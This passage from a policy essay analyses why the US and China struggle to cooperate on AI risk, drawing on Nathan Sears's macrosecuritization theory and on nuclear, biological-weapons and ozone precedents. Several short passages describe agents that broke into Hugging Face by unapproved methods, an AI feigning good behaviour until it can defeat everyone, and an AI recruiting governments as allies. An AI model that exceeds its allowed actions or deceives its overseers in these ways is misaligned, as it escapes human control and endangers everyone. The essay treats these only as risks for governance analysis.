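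Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a more careful model in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. The more the teams mind losing to one another, the more they skimp. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, since a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. This finding complicates the case made by the former officials who value the AI talks for what they reveal about China's capabilities. It doesn't count against sharing warnings about accidents, which need not reveal who is ahead.

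The Chinese government uses language much closer to that of a world community when it talks about AI. On 16 November a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, the China News Service reported. China has also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. But China has every reason to object to exclusion when other countries are shutting it out, and neither Beijing nor Washington has offered to put its own laboratories under anyone else's authority. Fagley's complaint of 1946 applies almost unchanged, because each government fears a rival with the new technology at least as much as it fears the technology itself.

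Xi and Trump were friendly in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and no known agreement between them on AI would bind the next president.

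## Why some dangers produced agreement and where AI fits

How the American and Chinese governments respond to AI depends largely on whether each fears the technology more than it fears the other government. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, built a general theory around that question. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed that governments make humanity's survival the aim of their security policy, and warned that the usual focus on national security could worsen threats to everyone. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so rarely do what he had proposed. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died in a fire the following March (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*).

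### Two accounts of one danger

Sears started from the work of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen, who in the 1990s studied how an issue becomes a matter of security. In their account, someone with standing declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. If the audience agrees, the government can do things that ordinary politics would not allow. The larger danger is not always the one treated this way. In 2001 road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans and terrorists killed about 3,000, but only terrorism led to a new government department, secret surveillance and two wars. Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for attempts to make an issue a matter of security on behalf of something larger than a country, such as the free world or, in the cases that interested Sears, all of humanity.

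No one can declare an emergency for humanity and act on it the way a president, with an army and a budget, can for a nation. A scientist or a UN secretary-general can announce that everyone is in danger, but must then persuade the great powers, which have the means to act and usually create the danger themselves. Haydn Belfield recalls in *Nathan Sears* (2023) that his colleague Sears compared eight leading states in 2021 and found that only the United States, Russia and China could destroy humanity.

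People inside each great power then argue over two accounts of the danger. According to the humanity account, the technology threatens everyone, so governments should restrain it together. In the national account, it will decide the contest with a rival, so the country must have it first. Governments can act together if leaders in all the great powers accept the humanity account at about the same time. If the leaders of one power prefer the national account, the others face a rival that is trying to get ahead, which makes the national account more accurate for them too. Macrosecuritization fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the danger. Fagley made roughly this point in 1946, but Sears also tried to explain when this failure happens.

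His explanation has three variables:

- how stable the distribution of power is, since a government that expects a rival to overtake it has more to fear from restraint
- which groups at home can sway the people a leader has to persuade, and what those groups want
- what the leaders themselves believe about the threats

Sears studied three cases closely. The earliest was the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, in which all three variables favoured the national account. The American monopoly was certain to end, though nobody knew when. The physicists who wanted international control had much less influence once the army had its bomb. Truman was only half persuaded that the weapon called for a step as drastic as international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

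### The weapon that generals could spare

Negotiations over the Biological Weapons Convention, which Sears traces from 1968 to 1972, went better. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. In November 1969, President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons.

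The balance of power was more stable than in 1946, because each superpower could already destroy the other with nuclear missiles. Few American generals wanted germ weapons, which could infect their own troops if the wind changed. Nixon thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter a germ attack, and his advisers worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weak countries more than it helped the United States. The case based on humanity's interests prevailed, but there was little national interest in opposing it.

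The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Belfield doubts that the convention should count as a success, since the Soviet programme became the largest ever and the only one with a destructive capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. His objection is strong because Sears himself counted an effort as a failure if states did not do enough to reduce the danger. The convention did survive, though. The United States lost little by complying while the Soviet Union cheated, so it had no strong reason to restart its own programme when it grew suspicious.

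### What companies told the White House

Sears's third case was AI from 2014 onwards. He finished the dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the case covers years when few politicians had heard of the danger. Later events are therefore a fair test of his theory, and so far they mostly support it.

China is close enough behind the United States to hope to catch up, so the distribution of power is unstable. The most influential domestic group in the United States is the AI industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large companies told the American government when it asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that would strengthen national security, and Amazon wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would serve security best. The article argues that once officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival,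 they find it very hard to justify serious regulation, because any rule can seem to help the enemy.

Many American politicians accept that the danger from AI is extreme. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four senators, from both parties, who warned that advanced AI might help someone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. But American officials often describe this misuse as coming from foreign adversaries and terrorists. A politician who believes such a warning can conclude that the country must stay ahead in AI, so greater alarm may strengthen the tendency to see the danger in national terms.

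In his last book, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and his two co-authors, both former technology executives, expected states to rush to be first with human-level AI. They also thought AI would put its own creators at great risk. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats these views as contradictory. Logically they may be, but governments seem to hold both without much difficulty.

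Sears's theory has a weakness that his cases don't remove. Observers usually infer which account prevailed from what governments did, so using that account to explain the governments' behaviour may only redescribe it. This matters for the ozone treaty, which Sears counted as at least a partial success. Reagan did not have to put humanity ahead of the United States, because cutting CFCs would have left Americans better off even if no other country had joined. Lewis-Jones argues that efforts to secure humanity's survival will succeed only if states come to see them as serving their own national security. If so, the two accounts compete only where the interests behind them diverge, and the size of that divergence by itself explains a good deal of what governments do.

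Scholars also disagree about how often macrosecuritization has worked. Sears thought the great powers had agreed to treat nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as threats to humanity, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov find no success on nuclear weapons or the climate. They differ partly because Sears treated efforts against the nuclear danger as several separate campaigns, some of which required much less of the great powers than giving up their arsenals.

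### Fewer wars and a worse one

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but stresses two other reasons why governments adopted the bomb and kept it. One is that in the 1940s people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. The other is that by the time most people accepted that it did, governments had built armies, alliances and factories around it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A new technology is easy to control at first but has become hard to control by the time people know what harm it does.

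The other reason is that nuclear weapons seemed to offer a large benefit by making major war less frequent. An example with invented numbers shows why a leader might be tempted to keep them. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a great-power war would break out once in 50 years and kill 50 million people. With them, it would break out once in 500 years and kill 2 billion. Nuclear weapons would then quadruple average deaths, from 1 million a year to 4 million. But by keeping them, a leader who serves for eight years would cut the chance of facing such a war from about 15 percent to less than 2 percent.

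The next leader has the same choice and the same reason to keep the weapons. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people in the near future get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on people in the distant future. Ordinary citizens could object, but although many Americans and Russians tell pollsters that a nuclear war might well kill them, few name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 Howard Schuman and colleagues found that Americans saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future, unlike unemployment, and felt they could do nothing about it.

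The 1990s help in judging between the lock-in argument and Sears's theory. Russia and the United States were on better terms than at any time since 1945, and neither seriously expected the other to attack. If rivalry had been the main obstacle, they should have been able to give up nuclear weapons. They made deep cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads, and Britain and France kept theirs too. Sears could answer that governments feared the rivalry might return, as it did. Even so, the decade suggests that friendship between great powers may not be enough to make them give up a dangerous technology once they depend on it.

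The same thing could happen with AI. If hospitals, armies and pension funds all come to rely on it before experts agree about the danger, the United States and China might find limiting it too disruptive, even if they were on good terms. Some people expect the worst risk from AI, unlike the nuclear danger, to end once researchers learn how to make very capable systems safe. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung doubt that there will be such a moment. They think making AI safe may be more like curing all disease than curing polio. In that case, the risk could stay low enough each year for governments to accept and still lead to a catastrophe over time.

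### Five dangers compared

Sears's three variables only partly capture the differences between the earlier cases. Treaty incentives also matter, as the trade limits on CFCs showed, and so does the physical nature of the danger.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone loss | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a will of its own | No | No | No | No | Not yet clear |
| A rival holds it | Yes | No | No | No, but governments blamed rivals | Yes |
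| Agreement that the danger is real | Wide, but not in 1945 | Wide after 1988 | Wide among scientists, less so among politicians | Wide | Wide that it is possible, little on how likely |
| Cost of acting | High | Low | High, but falling | High, but temporary | Low for testing, high for a long pause |
| Gain from defecting | Very large | Small | Moderate | Large while supplies are short | Unknown, perhaps very large |
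| Ease of checking compliance | Missiles fairly easy, warheads hard | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Exports easy, laboratories hard | Large data centres fairly easy, software hard |
| Warning before disaster | Days in a crisis, minutes in an attack | Decades | Decades | Weeks | Small incidents, then perhaps none |

AI needs the most explanation because several of its entries are forecasts. When pursuing goals that people give them, AI systems already use methods that nobody approved, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will go further and build a system with lasting aims of its own that it would defend against its makers.

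They also disagree about the odds of disaster. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, said at least 10 percent. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) traces some of the disagreement to a divide between security officials who call AI a threat to civilization and engineers who work with it every day and see gradual improvements, manageable risks and large benefits.

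The losses from restricting AI depend on what governments restrict. Testing a model for a few extra weeks costs a company little, especially if its rivals must do the same. Stopping the development of better models for several years could mean a great deal of lost sales and perhaps lost medicines. The gain from breaking an agreement is even harder to estimate. If other companies can copy a new model within months, the gain is small. But if the first country to build a very capable system can use it to build still better ones and stay permanently ahead, it gains more than any country ever has by cheating on a treaty.

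Some parts of checking compliance are easier than people often assume. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find those buildings and count the chips, but they would need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips are doing. A thief could also carry off a finished model on a few disks. Better methods may let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, which would make a small secret project more dangerous every year.

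AI is more like nuclear weapons than like any other danger in the table. The difference that offers the most hope for agreement is that AI might have a will of its own, which would make it the first of these dangers that could be an enemy of every government at once.

### An adversary that can make offers

The founding of federations gives some support to the hope that such an enemy would unite governments. No other danger in the table could have been an enemy of this kind, so comparing the dangers can't confirm or refute the idea.

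But an adversary with a will of its own can also recruit allies. When Hernán Cortés marched into Mexico in 1519, the people of Tlaxcala fought him at first, but they had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and soon decided that he was more useful as an ally. Two years later, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local people helped him destroy the Aztec capital. A capable AI, unlike an asteroid, could offer one government help against another, and a government that was losing a war might accept. It might also take the help without realizing that it was allying with an adversary, because it wrongly believed that it controlled the AI.

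People may never meet such an adversary. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous mainly because it amplifies human intelligence, power and contradiction, and less because of any hostile intent. On this view, people would experience the danger mostly as other people acting faster and with more force. An American official, for example, would see a stronger China, much as Fagley's contemporaries saw a Soviet Union with bombs.

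The other reason for hope is that only a few governments and companies need to agree. Only a handful of firms can train the most capable models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Having few parties helped greatly with CFCs but not with atomic energy, which two governments could have settled between them in 1946. It makes an agreement easier to write and monitor, but it doesn't give any party a reason to want one. The number of parties may also grow as computing becomes cheaper.

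However, rivals build and own AI. Of the dangers in the table, only nuclear weapons share this feature, and they led to useful treaties but never to an authority that could disarm a great power. Rivals also held biological weapons, yet they agreed to ban them in the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had given up the American ones because they were of little use to him. Rival ownership therefore seems to hinder agreement most when the technology also promises a great advantage.

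AI promises wealth as well as military power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder whose top rung will explode and kill everyone. Every other rung multiplies a climber's money by five, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. A climber who cared only about money would keep going unless the next rung had more than an 80 percent chance of exploding, because at 80 percent the average payoff equals what the climber already has. Most executives presumably also care about staying alive. But even if the risk at each rung were only 5 percent, a company that climbed ten rungs would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving.

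Governments might find it easier to stop developing dangerous AI if they followed the example of the ozone treaty, whose members gave up CFCs but kept their refrigerators. They could allow AI that reads X-rays and translates letters while banning the few systems that could escape control. This would work best if most of the wealth came from the safer systems and if researchers could tell where the danger began. They currently can't, and that uncertainty alone could cause an agreement to fail, as it did in some of the threshold games.

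Disagreement among experts may be less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators had an estimate of benefits so large that acting was justified even if the estimate was badly wrong. Agreement about a danger doesn't ensure that governments will share, either. Almost all of them agreed that COVID-19 was dangerous, and they still hoarded masks and vaccines. For AI, a government can find a respectable expert to support almost any estimate it likes. If it waits for the experts to agree, it may face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is hard to control because the economy and army are already built around it.

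A decisive disaster might also leave no time to unite. After the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders still had time to set up a hotline and limit nuclear tests. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that advanced AI would speed up events and remove the margin of error that has let badly matched values and institutions survive. A system capable of defeating everyone would also have reason to behave well until it was ready, so its behavior might be reassuring just before the disaster. But the systems that misbehaved in 2026 were far less capable, and people noticed. Within three months of the Hugging Face attack, Washington and Beijing promised each other an AI warning channel. Such incidents may be the best chance for fear to do what the realists hoped, if they remain frightening and survivable.

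Of these points, the gain from defecting probably matters most. It distinguishes germ weapons from nuclear weapons. Rivals held both, but governments mostly thought they could do without germ weapons, while they thought they needed nuclear ones. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to build a superintelligent system would lose control of it, they would have much less to gain by racing, however little they trusted each other.

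### In humanity's name

Sears wanted someone to speak for humanity, and Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who that would be. They point out that people who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded others as savages. Speaking of a single "humanity" can also hide how unequally people cause and suffer from extreme risks.

Hobson and Corry worry mainly about power. The language of security justifies emergency measures, so whoever decides that humanity faces an emergency can set ordinary politics aside. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and close, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. If the mere possibility of disaster justifies emergency powers, it is hard to say where those powers should end. Their example is Nick Bostrom's 2019 argument that preventing a cheap weapon of mass destruction might require watching everyone on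 earth. They fear that existing great powers would run any such system, and that it would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Sears counts as a success, allows five countries to have them and forbids its other members to acquire them. It has probably made nuclear war less likely, but it has also protected the status of the countries that got the weapons first. India, which never signed, has called this nuclear apartheid. An AI treaty could easily take the same form. American and Chinese laboratories would continue their work under supervision, and everyone else would promise not to start. Some of the companies that warn about extinction could also gain from safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

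Appeals to survival are also political. In *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, Considine (2025) argues that survival is not a self-evident goal that everyone can agree on before debate begins, since nuclear states have come to base their survival on the threat of total annihilation. Sears had similar doubts about his own work, writing to Belfield in 2020 that it was "guilty of papering-over difference" and that communities might rank threats differently.

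The best reply is that officials will claim emergency powers over AI whether or not anyone speaks for humanity. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that security agencies can classify information and decide who takes part in strategic AI programmes, which lets them control how the public hears about the programmes. They do this in the nation's name, and foreigners have no say. If others refuse to speak for humanity, the only declared emergency will be a national one, run by those agencies.

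The reply still needs limits on what people may do in humanity's name. Rita Floyd, a British scholar of security, has proposed several in her theory of just securitization. Emergency measures need a just cause, which requires a real threat, and a reasonable chance of success, meaning that leaders can expect them to be the best option available. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that leaders' duty to use such measures arises only after less harmful alternatives have failed. These conditions would make it very hard to justify watching everyone on earth because of a weapon that nobody has invented. They do not specify who should judge whether a government has met them, which is the question Hobson and Corry care about most.

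Governments may not need emergency powers to deal with AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* argues that countries will cooperate better and for longer if they manage AI as a risk, through ordinary policymaking, than if they declare it a threat. The ozone treaty supports this. Under its voting rule, neither rich nor poor countries could define the common interest alone. But the treaty had decades to work, and with AI, governments may not have that long.

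Limits on the largest AI data centres would also mainly affect a few very powerful companies and states, whereas Bostrom's surveillance would affect everyone, so much of the objection does not apply to them. But inspectors would need permission from the American and Chinese governments to enter, and those governments could then use the inspections to keep other countries from catching up.
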